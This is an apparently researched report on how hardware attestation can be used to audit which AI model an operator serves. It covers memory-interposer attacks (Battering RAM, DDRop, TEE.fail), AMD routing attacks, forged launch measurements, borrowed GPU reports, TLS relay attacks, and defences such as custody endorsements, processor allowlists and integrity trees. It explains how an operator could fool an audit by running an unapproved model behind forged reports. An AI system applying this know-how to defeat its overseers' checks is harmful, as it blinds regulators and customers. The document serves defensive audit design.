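Encryption alone doesn't let a processor detect whether data is in the right place. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, exploits this with an interposer that cost less than $50. The interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical storage, but only after the server has started and the processor has finished checking for such overlaps. The attacker can then capture ciphertext from one place and substitute it in another.

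This let the researchers read and write an SGX enclave's memory in plaintext. They also forged an AMD SEV-SNP report without stealing a key. As Keysight explains, they saved the encrypted launch measurement of an approved virtual machine, then restored it while a backdoored one was starting. The security processor decrypted the old measurement correctly and signed it. According to KU Leuven, someone with access to the motherboard can carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

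Battering RAM also works only on DDR4, because DDR5 modules receive their commands in a format that defeats the address trick. In September 2026, a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, which works on DDR5 by attacking freshness instead. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), it is the first interposer attack that actively interferes with DDR5, and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

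Suppose an address holds the value A and the processor writes B. The interposer makes the memory module discard the write without the processor detecting it. When the processor next reads the address, it receives the encrypted A, which decrypts correctly. An authentication code stored next to the data would not reveal the lost write, because the processor computed that code when it wrote A, and the code still matches. To detect the loss, the processor would need an independent record of which value it wrote last, and current server processors don't keep one.

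*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of parts at $159 per interposer system in a batch of ten. That excludes labour and research, but the team has published its designs, so another attacker would not have to repeat much of the research. The interposer runs at the memory's normal speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which a verifier could look for. The attacker needs only one short visit to the machine and carries out the rest of the attack in software.

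### A forged measurement on Intel TDX

De Meulemeester and colleagues used lost writes to take over the page tables of a TDX virtual machine. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory, so whoever controls it decides which memory the program can reach. On TDX, the host must not touch these tables. Trusted Intel software called the TDX module manages them and clears each new table by writing empty entries. If those writes are lost, the table keeps whatever the attacker left in that memory earlier. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address in the server.

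The damage depends on the memory protection mode. In logical integrity mode, TDX's default, the researchers corrupted the settings of a victim's virtual machine until its debug bit turned on. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success because the altered data decrypted to random bits. With debugging on, the host could copy the victim's memory unencrypted. The researchers then restored the original settings, and the virtual machine kept running with its attestation status unchanged. A verifier who checked the debug bit before and after such an attack would see nothing wrong, but the operator would have a copy of the connection key.

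Cryptographic integrity mode uses authentication codes to stop one virtual machine from tampering with another, but attackers can still tamper with their own virtual machine because their changes carry valid codes. In either mode, the researchers could forge a report by starting their own virtual machine with any software they liked, replacing its recorded launch measurement with that of a legitimate system, and requesting a report. The TDX module produced a valid report containing the false measurement.

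For a model audit, this is probably the most damaging result after TEE.fail. The auditor relies on the firmware recorded in the launch measurement (MRTD) to correctly measure whatever loads next. Malicious firmware with a forged MRTD could enter the hashes of the audited kernel and command line into the RTMR registers and then load something else. The reported values would all match the expected ones, including the root hash of the weights.

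The operator could use one server with an interposer to request reports for connections that end at a hundred other servers, without modifying those servers. Audited software prevents this by putting only its own connection key into a report, but a rogue virtual machine can put in any value. The reports would all trace back to the same processor, so a verifier who counted reports per processor might notice, but one who checked each connection separately would not.

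DDRop works on AMD too, where it can make a confidential virtual machine continue with old data that the attacker chose. But De Meulemeester and colleagues report the forged measurement for TDX, not for SEV-SNP. Across the four attacks, the results on the two makers' processors compare as follows:

| Attack | Missing property | Equipment | Result on Intel | Result on AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (DDR4) | randomised encryption | about $1,000 | theft of an SGX attestation key | none reported |
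| Battering RAM (DDR4) | integrity and freshness | under $50 | reading and writing of SGX memory | false report with a replayed measurement |
| TEE.fail (DDR5) | randomised encryption | under $1,000 | theft of a PCK; forged SGX and TDX reports | theft of signing keys from a virtual machine |
| DDRop (DDR5) | freshness | $159 in parts | exposure of TDX memory; forged launch measurement | old data in a virtual machine |

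### Attacks that need no physical access

An operator who controls the host's software may not have to open the machine. In AMD processors, an internal network called the Infinity Fabric carries data between the cores, the memory and the security processor. According to the *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, this network is a weak point because the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server) and the hypervisor can both configure it, although SEV-SNP treats both as untrusted. The security processor depends on the same network for everything it reads and writes.

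*Mior* (2026) describes one way to exploit this. Malicious software on the host reroutes the security processor's reads and writes from memory to a device the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass, but the security processor has never set up the table that records which memory belongs to which virtual machine. The hypervisor can then read and change the memory of confidential virtual machines, or forge valid attestation reports. For an auditor, the outcome is as bad as with the interposer attacks, and the attacker needs no hardware.

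Intel's processors resist this family of attacks better. *Fabricked* (2026), which describes an earlier member of the family, notes that Intel supplies signed software to configure its platforms, while AMD gives motherboard makers a lot of freedom and then has the security processor check the result. *Staleus*, a related attack, doesn't apply to Intel's TDX because TDX doesn't rely on a separate security processor for its security. But TDX has had serious software flaws. A joint review by Intel and Microsoft examined 29 possible lines of attack and confirmed six vulnerabilities. Three broke TDX's central security guarantee, either through forged attestation data or through a complete takeover of the TDX module.

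### What the makers fix and what they leave

AMD takes responsibility for the routing attacks because its threat model assumes a malicious host. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) reports that AMD accepted its attack, which is closely related to Mior, as in scope, assigned two CVEs and issued an advisory. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes another such flaw in some Zen 5 products, which lets an administrator change the routing because the security processor's firmware does not verify a lock. AMD rates its severity 5.9 out of 10 and fixes it through BIOS updates. That rating seems low for a customer who relies on attestation, since the flaw can undermine the integrity of the whole virtual machine.

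However, whether an attack is software or physical does not fully determine how the companies respond. AMD's *TDXRay* puts a set of side-channel techniques out of scope even though they run entirely on the host. These techniques reveal information indirectly, through the pattern of a virtual machine's memory accesses. By contrast, AMD assigned a CVE to *SKYFALL*, in which privileged software recovers a confidential virtual machine's data from leftovers in the processor's cache. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers an attack that needs physical access. The company released updates for it in December 2025, while insisting that it fell outside the threat model.

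Whether a flaw can be fixed matters more to a verifier than who accepts responsibility for it. Firmware and microcode flaws usually can be fixed, and the attestation report lists the versions in use, so a verifier can refuse machines that lack the update. The weak point is the delay before a flaw is disclosed. Giersfeld and colleagues told AMD about BreakFAST on September 26, 2025, and the parties kept it secret until May 12, 2026. During those seven and a half months, a verifier could not have known to distrust a fully updated machine.

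New AMD firmware also gives the chip a new attestation key, so the verifier can stop accepting an old key that was stolen before the update. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that software alone can extract the secret seed behind all of these keys from AMD's Milan processors. The attacker first runs their own code on the security processor, then exploits weak access controls around the fuses that store the seed. Someone with the seed should be able to compute the key for any later firmware version, so no update would make that chip's signatures trustworthy again.

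Microcode and firmware updates cannot fix the interposer attacks on existing Intel processors. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change these processors' memory encryption. New firmware could give a machine a new PCK, but the owner could steal that one in the same way. Deterministic encryption and missing freshness will therefore remain until processors with new memory designs replace the existing ones.

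Intel recommends cryptographic integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon processors and on the Xeon 6 models with performance cores. Intel says the mode adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, in which two addresses share the same storage. A verifier should probably insist on it, because it also blocks DDRop's attack on other people's virtual machines. But the mode's authentication codes only detect altered data, so they miss a passive interposer such as TEE.fail's, which alters nothing. The mode also doesn't prevent DDRop's forged launch measurement, so an operator still has at least two ways to produce a false report.

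Neither company treated the 2025 interposer attacks as defects, because both put physical attacks out of scope. Intel disclosed in October 2025 that the security company Fortanix had warned it of a possible attack using an interposer to replay old data. Intel therefore already knew DDRop's basic idea when that attack appeared eleven months later.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the companies' reasoning. He accepts that the attacks need physical access but argues that this is exactly the threat secure enclaves should protect against. Intel and AMD did not promise this protection, since both had excluded these attacks in writing years before, but an audit needs it. The operator by definition also meets the remaining requirements of TEE.fail, which are control of the operating system and a few minutes with the machine.

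### One stolen key is enough

With the stolen PCK, Chuang and colleagues could sign forged reports on any processor, even if the machine the key came from was switched off. Keysight points out that each Intel platform has its own key, so a theft compromises only that processor's identity. But a thief can still use that one identity to forge reports for any number of machines, because a verifier can't tell whether the thief or the genuine enclave made a signature. Keysight calls this "Break Once, Run Everywhere".

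The risk grows with the number of processors that the verifier is willing to accept. Suppose there are N of them, and that over the period of the audit each has the same independent chance q of losing its key to a thief. Every key stays safe with probability (1 − q)^N, so the chance that at least one key is available to a forger is:

1 − (1 − q)^N

If each processor independently has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, the risk that at least one is compromised is about 1% for 10 processors, 9.5% for 100, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.9% for 10,000. To keep the total risk at 1% with 10,000 processors, the verifier would need each processor's chance to be about one in a million, which is hard to believe when someone can extract a processor's secrets with second-hand equipment.

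If processors have different chances of theft, q₁, q₂ and so on, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…, which is never lower than the largest single chance. Adding well-guarded processors therefore can't make up for a badly guarded one. If the verifier accepts Milan processors, a seed from one old Milan server anywhere in the world would be enough to sign for all the operator's machines, even if the operator runs the newest servers behind excellent security.

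The formula also wrongly treats thefts as independent accidents, when one method tends to work on every processor of the same generation. If the thief is the operator under audit, it can deliberately choose the machine, practise on spares and try again after a failure. For that machine, q is close to the probability that the method works at all, which nobody can assume is small after TEE.fail.

An operator could also steal a key outside the data centre, because Intel certifies processors for being genuine, regardless of who owns them. The operator could buy an extra server, register it in the normal way, extract its key in an office and use that key for the audited servers. Cameras and seals on the audited servers would show nothing unusual. The operator could also buy a stolen key from someone else, without touching any hardware.

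A verifier can block this route by accepting reports only from listed processors, as Chuang and colleagues suggest. N then falls from the number of compatible processors in the world to the few hundred or few thousand that serve the model. But these processors are in the operator's building, so q for each of them depends on who can open the server and whether anyone else would find out.

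## Tying a report to a known machine in a known place

The attacks on encrypted memory let an operator produce false reports. An operator can also cheat by presenting a true report about a different machine from the one that answers the customer. Researchers have done this with GPU reports and with the encrypted connections that verifiers rely on. Several companies have responded with signed statements about where a processor is and who controls it.

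### Borrowed GPU reports

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, a Phala Network toolkit for running ordinary containers inside TDX. They forged the TDX report with an Intel key they had stolen, but for the GPU they only needed a genuine report from another computer. This let two applications, a tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks and a front end for a language model, pass NVIDIA's attestation.

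According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, nothing in an NVIDIA report identifies the virtual machine that uses the GPU. The verifier's nonce shows only that the report is recent, so an operator can forward the nonce to any genuine GPU and pass back the signed answer.

Normally the CPU side makes up for this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the GPU's protection works only together with a TEE on the CPU. The measured software in the confidential virtual machine can check that a GPU report comes from the GPU at the other end of its encrypted channel. A remote verifier relies on that check but can't see it. If the CPU's report is false, the check may not be happening, and the GPU's report then shows only that a protected GPU exists somewhere.

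Intel (2026) now offers a service that checks a virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs in one workflow. The service probably wouldn't have stopped the attack by Chuang and colleagues, because their forged CPU report had a valid signature.

### Diverted connections

Customers reach a model over TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. Attested TLS ties the session to an attestation report, usually through REPORTDATA. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the session to the report. None prevented a relay in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The problem affects Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp and Contrast, a product of the security company Edgeless Systems.

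*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) distinguishes two attacks on attested TLS. In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the client's connection from the intended machine to another machine whose TEE has identical measurements. The client can't tell because the two TEEs' reports agree in everything it checks. In a relay attack, the attacker opens a session with the genuine server and reuses the session data from the server's report in a separate session with the client.

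Sakurai argues that binding the report to the server's certificate makes the relay much harder. An attacker can pass along a report whose REPORTDATA contains only a nonce. If REPORTDATA also contains the certificate, the attacker needs either the matching private key, which should never leave the TEE, or the attestation key. Under Sakurai's assumptions, only a physical attack could extract either key. That would make Sardar's findings less alarming for a customer whose cloud keeps strangers away from the servers, but it does little to reassure someone auditing the machine's owner, because the owner is free to attempt the physical attack.

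*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ties the report to the fresh key material that the current version of TLS creates for every connection. Its system, TLSLatch, attests that this material originated inside the protected virtual machine and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. A stolen certificate key should then no longer be enough to impersonate the server, although a stolen attestation key still would be. TLSLatch is meant to stop an eavesdropper who reads each request and forwards it to the legitimate service so that everything appears to work. An operator under audit would not need to forward requests, because it could answer them from the unapproved model.

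| Evidence | What it links together | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GPU report | a GPU, its firmware and the nonce | which computer uses the GPU |
| CPU report with a nonce only | a processor, its software and the nonce | which server is at the other end of the connection |
| CPU report with a nonce and the server's certificate | a processor, its software and the server's long-term key | whether someone is using a copy of that key elsewhere |
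| CPU report with the session's own key material | a processor, its software and one session | where the processor is and who can open it |

### What a custody endorsement adds

None of this evidence includes a location. A custody endorsement adds a signed statement of who physically controls a given processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, treats custody as a third layer beside isolation and measurement. Chip makers supply the other two, but they can't build in custody because a processor can't detect whose building it is in, so someone who knows has to vouch for who controls it.

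An endorsement is wrong if the signer lied, kept a careless inventory, or hasn't noticed that a server is missing, whereas an attestation report is wrong if somebody has broken the hardware or stolen a key.

The simplest schemes connect an endorsement to a report through the processor's ID. Intel's and AMD's attestation evidence already includes an ID unique to the processor or platform, and the endorser signs that ID. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, takes the ID from it or from the chip maker's certificate, and compares it with the endorsed one. If the verifier skipped the comparison, an attacker could send a report from their own machine alongside a big cloud provider's published endorsement.

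The comparison also rules out some stolen keys. As Sakurai notes, the chip maker's certificate ties an attestation key to the ID of the machine it came from. Someone who extracts a key from a server at home can't change that ID, which no trusted organisation has endorsed.

### Four ways to endorse a machine

| Scheme | What the signer vouches for | Signer | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual TPM certificates | the key of a virtual security chip in the cloud | cloud company | in use on Azure |
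| Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) | a platform's ID and its owner's name | owner, cloud or fleet manager | draft specification with open-source tools from Intel |
| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | the key of a security chip in the server, which the TEE's report then refers to | cloud company | prototype on Google Cloud |
| Proof of Cloud registry | a processor's ID and its location | alliance of companies | lowest of three levels in operation |

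**Virtual TPM certificates.** A TPM is a security chip that records what a computer boots and signs the record. Cloud providers give each virtual machine a software version, called a virtual TPM. On Azure, the certificate for the virtual TPM's signing key leads to a Microsoft root certificate, so a verifier who accepts it knows that the machine is in Azure. But *Physical integrity* explains that the MRTD in Azure's TDX reports covers a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's system, not the system itself, whose boot measurements come from the virtual TPM. Microsoft has published the source code of that layer, but outsiders can't rebuild it and match the result to the MRTD.

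Google uses Intel's standard TDX reports, which an auditor can check directly. *Mind the Gap*, by Flashbots, the company behind BuilderNet, says Google also signs certificates for its virtual TPMs. However, according to *Physical integrity*, no Google signature connects a TDX or SEV-SNP report to Google's buildings. Google publishes its firmware, so anyone could run it on a machine in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from a Google data centre.

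Amazon signs the whole attestation document for its Nitro Enclaves, so the check is simple. But Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so it offers no protection against an Amazon insider who can reach the server. For registered cloud companies, AMD processors can sign reports with a key derived from a secret that AMD manages for each cloud. The signature shows which cloud the report came from.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a platform ownership endorsement as a small signed file that links a Platform Instance Identity (PIID) to a named owner, preferably identified by domain name. The PIID already appears in Intel's attestation evidence. All three authors work at Intel, but Intel doesn't sign the endorsements or decide who may issue them. The signer doesn't have to be the owner either, so each verifier has to decide whose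 signature to accept.

According to Flashbots, a cloud would record the permanent IDs of its processors as they enter its supply chain. An Intel-signed manifest then shows which processors belong to the platform with a given PIID. If the owner resets a machine before selling it, the machine gets a new PIID and the old endorsement no longer matches.

This depends on the owner remembering to reset the machine. The format has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement. Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default, a long time for a server that someone may sell, move or steal. Bronk and colleagues advise shorter periods and suggest renewing endorsements alongside Intel's security updates. The only implementations they list are Intel's tools for creating and checking endorsements.

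POE covers only Intel platforms. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does much the same with ordinary certificates on Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and lets an organisation revoke machines one at a time. In a prototype, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds for TDX.

**Data Center Execution Assurance.** DCEA comes from the paper *Proof of Cloud* and also covers a harder case, in which a tenant rents a bare server and controls all the software on it. A dishonest tenant could run the confidential virtual machine on hardware at home and forward the TPM's part of the check to the rented server. The paper calls this a mix-and-match attack. DCEA prevents it in four steps:

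1. The rented server boots with an Intel feature that records the firmware, the kernel and the virtual TPM software in the physical TPM.
2. The TPM creates a signing key that works only while those records match the approved software.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the public half of that key into its TDX report.
4. The verifier sends fresh nonces, checks that the report refers to the right key and that the two sets of measurements agree, and follows the TPM's certificate to the cloud company.

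The paper includes a mathematical proof that this works even if all the host's software is malicious, but the proof assumes the attacker can't forge hardware signatures. TEE.fail weakens that assumption. With a stolen Intel key, a tenant could put the hash of the rented server's TPM key into a forged report and copy the expected measurements. A verifier would probably need to compare processor IDs as well. DCEA also requires clouds to give tenants access to the TPM and to support the measured boot, which not all do.

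**The Proof of Cloud registry** shares its name with the DCEA paper but belongs to an alliance of companies. At Level 1, people verify in person that a specific provider controls specific hardware. Level 2 would add DCEA, and Level 3 would monitor machines continuously. *Physical integrity* reports that only Level 1 is in operation, and expresses doubt that the alliance can scale in-person verification of every processor. Sakurai adds that new entries need a majority vote.

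Proof of Cloud's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server* documents the software that uses the registry. The server checks the signature on a report, extracts the processor's ID and looks for it on a list of approved machines and a list of revoked ones. If the machine is approved and not revoked, the server signs a token confirming this. The revocation list is built into the software, so a new revocation seems to take effect only after someone installs a new version.

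A shared registry depends less on any one company than a cloud provider's own certificate does, but its members have a stake in its contents. Phala, one of the platforms behind the project, uses the registry to assure customers that their workloads run only on approved processors in verified data centres. A regulator would want to know whether members can vote on machines they use themselves.

### An AI company that rents from an independent cloud

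With any of these schemes, a verifier can learn whose building a machine is in. That is enough only if the verifier trusts the building's owner not to attack the machine.

If the AI company under audit rents its servers from an independent cloud, the endorsement adds a lot of security because the company chooses the software but can't open the servers. Its engineers could still extract a key from a server they bought, but the verifier would reject that server's ID, so they would need a key from one of the cloud's machines. *Physical integrity* describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and considers Amazon's and Microsoft's comparable. An attacker would have to get past such controls to reach the server before starting a TEE.fail attack, which may take only about 15 minutes.

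The DCEA paper states that this relies on the data centre being a neutral third party with more to lose than to gain from a physical attack. That assumption is weaker when the AI company is one of the cloud provider's largest customers, or when the provider owns part of the AI company and would profit from the unapproved model.

Flashbots points out that a dishonest data centre operator could secretly pass endorsed machines to an accomplice without resetting them. The accomplice could then run them anywhere with valid endorsements, and one machine might be enough for an attack. A thief who restarts a stolen server without resetting it can also run it with a valid endorsement, until the endorsement expires or the cloud provider notices. Flashbots therefore compares these schemes to a "supply chain snapshot", which depends on the provider's records and maintenance.

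A cloud provider may be able to attack a virtual machine without touching the hardware. The host gives every virtual machine ACPI tables, which describe the available hardware and can contain code for the guest's kernel to run. According to *Physical integrity*, this code can read and write the guest's private memory, and Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on an SEV-SNP server. Properly configured TDX firmware measures the tables, but Google publishes no signed values to compare the measurements with. An auditor who relies on a cloud should require those values.

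Even so, collusion is riskier than cheating alone, because it involves people at two companies and any of them could talk. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted in *Physical integrity*, doubts that a cloud would steal from its customers, because "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". Her argument is less reassuring if only a few people need to know about one missing server. But a verifier is still much better off when the suspect doesn't own the building and would need the owner's help to cheat.

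Governments can also force a cloud to cooperate. The US government can demand records through a national security letter, which the recipient has to keep secret. *Physical integrity* reports that it issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. The essay argues that a cloud under such pressure could capture data as it enters and leaves a TEE. It also speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of the processors they sell, which a government could then demand.

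This is a serious problem for privacy but matters less for an audit, because handing over records doesn't change which model a server runs. Processor secrets would matter, since anyone who held them could forge reports, but the essay offers no direct evidence that the chip makers keep them. A domestic regulator also has little reason to expect its own government to help a company deceive it. An inspector from a rival country has to be more careful, because separate ownership of the AI company, the cloud and the chip maker may not offer much protection if all three are subject to the same government.

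Running the same workload on several clouds could help. *Physical integrity* notes that integrity gets stronger with more operators, because one honest operator is enough to reveal a discrepancy. Secrecy gets weaker, since data can leak from any of them. An audit mainly needs integrity, so a verifier might ask a company to use clouds in different countries and accept some extra risk to customers' prompts.

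### A company that serves models from its own data centres

If the company under audit owns the building, these schemes still work as designed but add very little. With POE, the company could sign a truthful statement that it owns the servers. With DCEA, it would certify its own TPMs. A Proof of Cloud witness could confirm that the servers are in the company's data centre, which the verifier probably knew already. None of this evidence would show whether an engineer had opened a server.

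Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the endorsing organisation's machines, and makes the organisation responsible for its own security. The DCEA paper likewise assumes that the provider won't carry out physical attacks. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, had earlier suggested that clouds publish lists of their processor IDs. They conceded that this would not increase trust in the cloud, because users would still depend on it for physical protection.

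Self-signed endorsements also don't stop the company from using a key extracted from a spare server. The company could endorse that server along with the rest of its fleet, and the verifier would see one more valid ID.

After TEE.fail, Secret Labs, which sells private AI services, told customers that it operates all the servers for these services itself, in certified clouds, and that outside attackers would gain nothing from the attack. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the risk from Secret Labs itself. A customer who wants protection from Secret Labs has to rely on the cloud providers to keep Secret Labs' staff away from the hardware.

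An outside signer would help somewhat. POE already allows the signer and the owner to be different, so a regulator or an inspection firm could issue the endorsements for a company's data centre. Compliance rules offer some precedent. MITRE's *CRAF Annex A Compliance Control Mapping* (2026) notes that some security controls, including selected requirements for sensitive US government systems, explicitly require evidence independent of the cloud provider. An independent signature could stop the company from endorsing a secret spare server, but it wouldn't prevent the company from opening the endorsed ones.

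As a more thorough remedy, a regulator could require an AI company to serve audited models only from machines that someone else owns and guards. A company with its own data centres could transfer some of its servers to an independent custodian, which would control the locks and employ the repair staff. That would be expensive and intrusive, and the custodian would need enough other income to act against the AI company's wishes. But it would probably strengthen the audit more than any of the four schemes, since an endorsement can only document an existing separation between the AI company and the hardware's owner.

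### The verifier's own list of processors

Verifiers can keep their own allowlist, of the kind that Chuang and colleagues suggest. To build it, an inspector could record the ID of each processor that will serve the audited model. The verifier's software would then reject reports signed with a spare server's key, even if the company had endorsed that server. The verifier could also remove a suspicious machine from the list immediately, whereas revocation through the chip maker may take time.

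A fixed list makes it easier to notice when one machine is producing reports for many. If 1,000 listed processors share the traffic evenly, each ID should appear in about 0.1% of the reports. If an operator used one server to produce reports for itself and 100 others, as DDRop would allow, that server's ID would appear in about 10%. A single customer would not see this pattern, so the customers' software would have to send the IDs to the verifier. The operator could avoid detection by attacking more servers and spreading the reports among them, but that would take more work and create more chances of getting caught.

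An inspector building the list can't be sure that a report requested over the network came from the server in front of them, because that server could forward the request to a machine in another room. The inspector would have to disconnect the server from the network first and read the ID on the spot. A key stolen before the inspection, for example in transit, could also stay valid. Sakurai suggests resetting a machine when it enters service, to clear platform data that someone could later use to forge reports, and an inspector could insist on watching the reset. A reset would not help with AMD's Milan processors, where the secret seed is in fuses that nobody can rewrite.

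The list also needs constant maintenance. In a fleet of thousands, technicians will regularly replace failed processors, and each new one will need an inspection before it can serve the audited model. If the verifier waives that inspection to keep the service running, the operator can easily add a machine whose key it has already stolen. Publishing the list would let customers check it themselves, but it would also show competitors how many servers the company has.

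The verifier needs a separate list of the identities of the fleet's GPUs. With this list, it can reject a report that the operator borrowed from a GPU outside the fleet. The operator could still borrow a report from a listed GPU in the next rack, because the report does not show which computer is using that GPU.

A list of processors cannot reveal undeclared machines that answer customers without sending reports, and it cannot protect the listed machines from their owner. If a company with its own data centre extracted a listed server's key, every report it forged with that key would carry an ID the verifier had approved.

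## What processors and their makers would have to change

A list of approved processors protects a verifier from the hardware's owner only if the processors can withstand that owner's attacks. Intel once sold processors that protected data in memory from such attacks fairly well, but only in small amounts. Even with safe memory, an owner could still attack the keys inside the chip, and a state could pressure the chip's maker.

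### How an integrity tree catches old data

As *SecDDR* (2022) explains, old data still matches its old authentication code, so the processor has to know which version to expect. It can keep a counter for every 64-byte line of memory, increase it with each write, and compute the code from the data and the counter. But at 7 bytes each, the counters for 512 GB of memory would take 56 GB. No processor has room for that, so the counters have to go into the same untrusted memory, where an attacker can restore old counters along with the old data.

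An integrity tree protects these counters with more counters. Each node is a 64-byte line that holds eight 56-bit counters and a 56-bit authentication code. Each counter in the lowest level belongs to one line of data, while each counter in a higher level belongs to one node in the level below and goes up whenever that node changes. A node's authentication code depends on its own eight counters and on its counter in the parent node. The top node has no parent, so the processor stores that node's counter, called the root, on the chip.

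Suppose a line holds the value A and its counter stands at 41. The processor writes B, raises the counter to 42 and computes a new code from B and 42. The node with that counter has now changed, so its own counter in the level above rises from 907 to 908, and so on up to the root. An attacker who wants the processor to accept A again has three options:

1. Put back A and its old code, or discard the write as DDRop does. The processor computes the code for A with counter 42, gets a different result and rejects the data.
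2. Also put back the old node, where the counter is still 41. A now passes, but the node's code fits 907 and the parent has 908.
3. Put back every node on the path to the top. These nodes all agree with one another, but the top one doesn't fit the counter on the chip.

The third option would work if the root were also in memory, but the root never leaves the processor, so an interposer on the memory bus can't change it.

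Older designs build the tree from hashes of the data. According to *The Secure Machine* (2018), a tree that protects only the counters gives the same security and is smaller, so more of it fits in the processor's cache. The counters can also be used in the encryption, so that every write looks different on the bus. This design would therefore stop both TEE.fail's dictionary and DDRop's lost writes.

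The tree grows with the memory it protects. With eight children per node, 128 MB needs 7 levels and 512 GB needs 11:

| | 128 MB | 512 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 64-byte lines | 2²¹ = 8⁷ | 2³³ = 8¹¹ |
| Levels | 7 | 11 |
| Size of the lowest level | 16 MB | 64 GB |
| Size of the whole tree | about 18 MB | about 73 GB |

Each level of the tree can add a memory access, because the processor may have to fetch a node to check the one below it. It can stop at the first node already in its cache, which an interposer can't alter. In the smaller tree, everything above the lowest level takes up about 2.3 MB and easily fits in the cache. In the larger tree, the three lowest levels take up 73 GB, which is too much to cache. A program that jumps around in memory could therefore need three extra reads for every useful one, and more if the upper levels don't fit in the cache either.

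An AI server would probably slow down less than a database. It reads the weights in order, so neighbouring lines share tree nodes, and it does most of its work in GPU memory, which the tree does not cover.

### Why Intel gave up the tree

The first version of SGX, for PCs and single-processor servers, had an integrity tree. Intel removed it when it brought SGX to larger servers. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first released by Intel in 2021) explains why. Customers had begun to put whole applications into enclaves, which needed far more protected memory than Intel had planned for. Storing more counters on the chip increases the amount of memory the tree can protect only in proportion to the number of counters. Adding a level to the tree multiplies that amount by eight, but the larger tree takes up more memory and slows programs down,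 because fetching it uses memory bandwidth.

Intel considered better caching but instead dropped the integrity tree, which left only a small delay from encryption. According to Johnson and colleagues, customers lost integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks in exchange. *SecScale* (2024), an academic paper proposing a design for server TEEs, describes this as sacrificing a key security guarantee.

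The tree had also blocked some software attacks, such as making two addresses lead to the same memory. Intel replaced that protection with a marker bit on each line and a check for overlapping addresses when the server starts. Battering RAM later got around the check by creating the overlap after the server had started.

Intel kept replay protection on the link between processors in the same server. It adds much less overhead there, because each message crosses the link once and the processors at both ends can keep count. A memory module has to return any of billions of lines at any time, so each line needs its own counter.

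Intel doesn't appear to have announced a replacement that restores freshness. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will concentrate on TDX after Diamond Rapids, adding trusted connections to other devices and post-quantum cryptography. Neither feature would detect old data in memory. ServeTheHome (2026) describes a memory encryption engine in Diamond Rapids, due in 2027, that covers both ordinary memory modules and memory attached through CXL, a newer type of link. That extends encryption to more memory but doesn't show that the encryption is stronger. AMD plans no mitigation for interposers in SEV-SNP. Since companies use servers for years, an auditor should probably expect machines without freshness into the 2030s.

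A compromise with less overhead might be to build a tree over only the data that attestation depends on. On TDX, that would include the page tables and the records with each virtual machine's launch measurement. With 8 bytes for every 4-kilobyte page, the page tables of a 512 GB server take up about 1 GB. A tree over 1 GB needs 8 levels and would slow only accesses to these tables. It would probably have stopped DDRop's forged measurement, which depended on a corrupted page table. But the virtual machine's own memory could still return old data, and an eavesdropper could still build a dictionary.

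### Encrypting every write differently

Randomised encryption is a simpler fix for the dictionary problem than a tree. The processor would store the random number for each write next to the data. At 8 bytes per line, these numbers would take up 64 GB on a 512 GB server, and moving them would use extra bandwidth.

Encrypting each memory line with a fresh random number wouldn't help against DDRop, because an old line with its old random number still decrypts correctly. If the processor used a counter instead and kept it in unprotected memory, an attacker could put back an old counter and make the processor use the same value twice. In the most common form of counter-based encryption, comparing the two ciphertexts then reveals how the two plaintexts differ. Counters therefore work best with an integrity tree.

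Peters, Alich and colleagues (2026) note in *Counters and Nonces for Mitigating Ciphertext Side Channels* that most existing countermeasures have a narrow scope and don't address the root cause, which is deterministic encryption. Chuang and colleagues say that making non-deterministic encryption work for a terabyte of memory still needs research.

Software can already do some of this. Intel suggests that programs with predictable data put random values into spare space or combine them with the data. The program has to choose new values for every write, because adding randomness once only makes the dictionary larger. Each 64-byte line consists of four separately encrypted 16-byte blocks, so random values in one block don't protect the other three.

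Intel could rewrite its own signing programs this way without changing the hardware. That would probably block the method TEE.fail used to extract the certified key, and it seems worth doing even if nothing else changes. But the people who write inference servers would have to protect their connection keys in the same way, because one unprotected library would be enough to give the operator a key.

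### Memory inside the package

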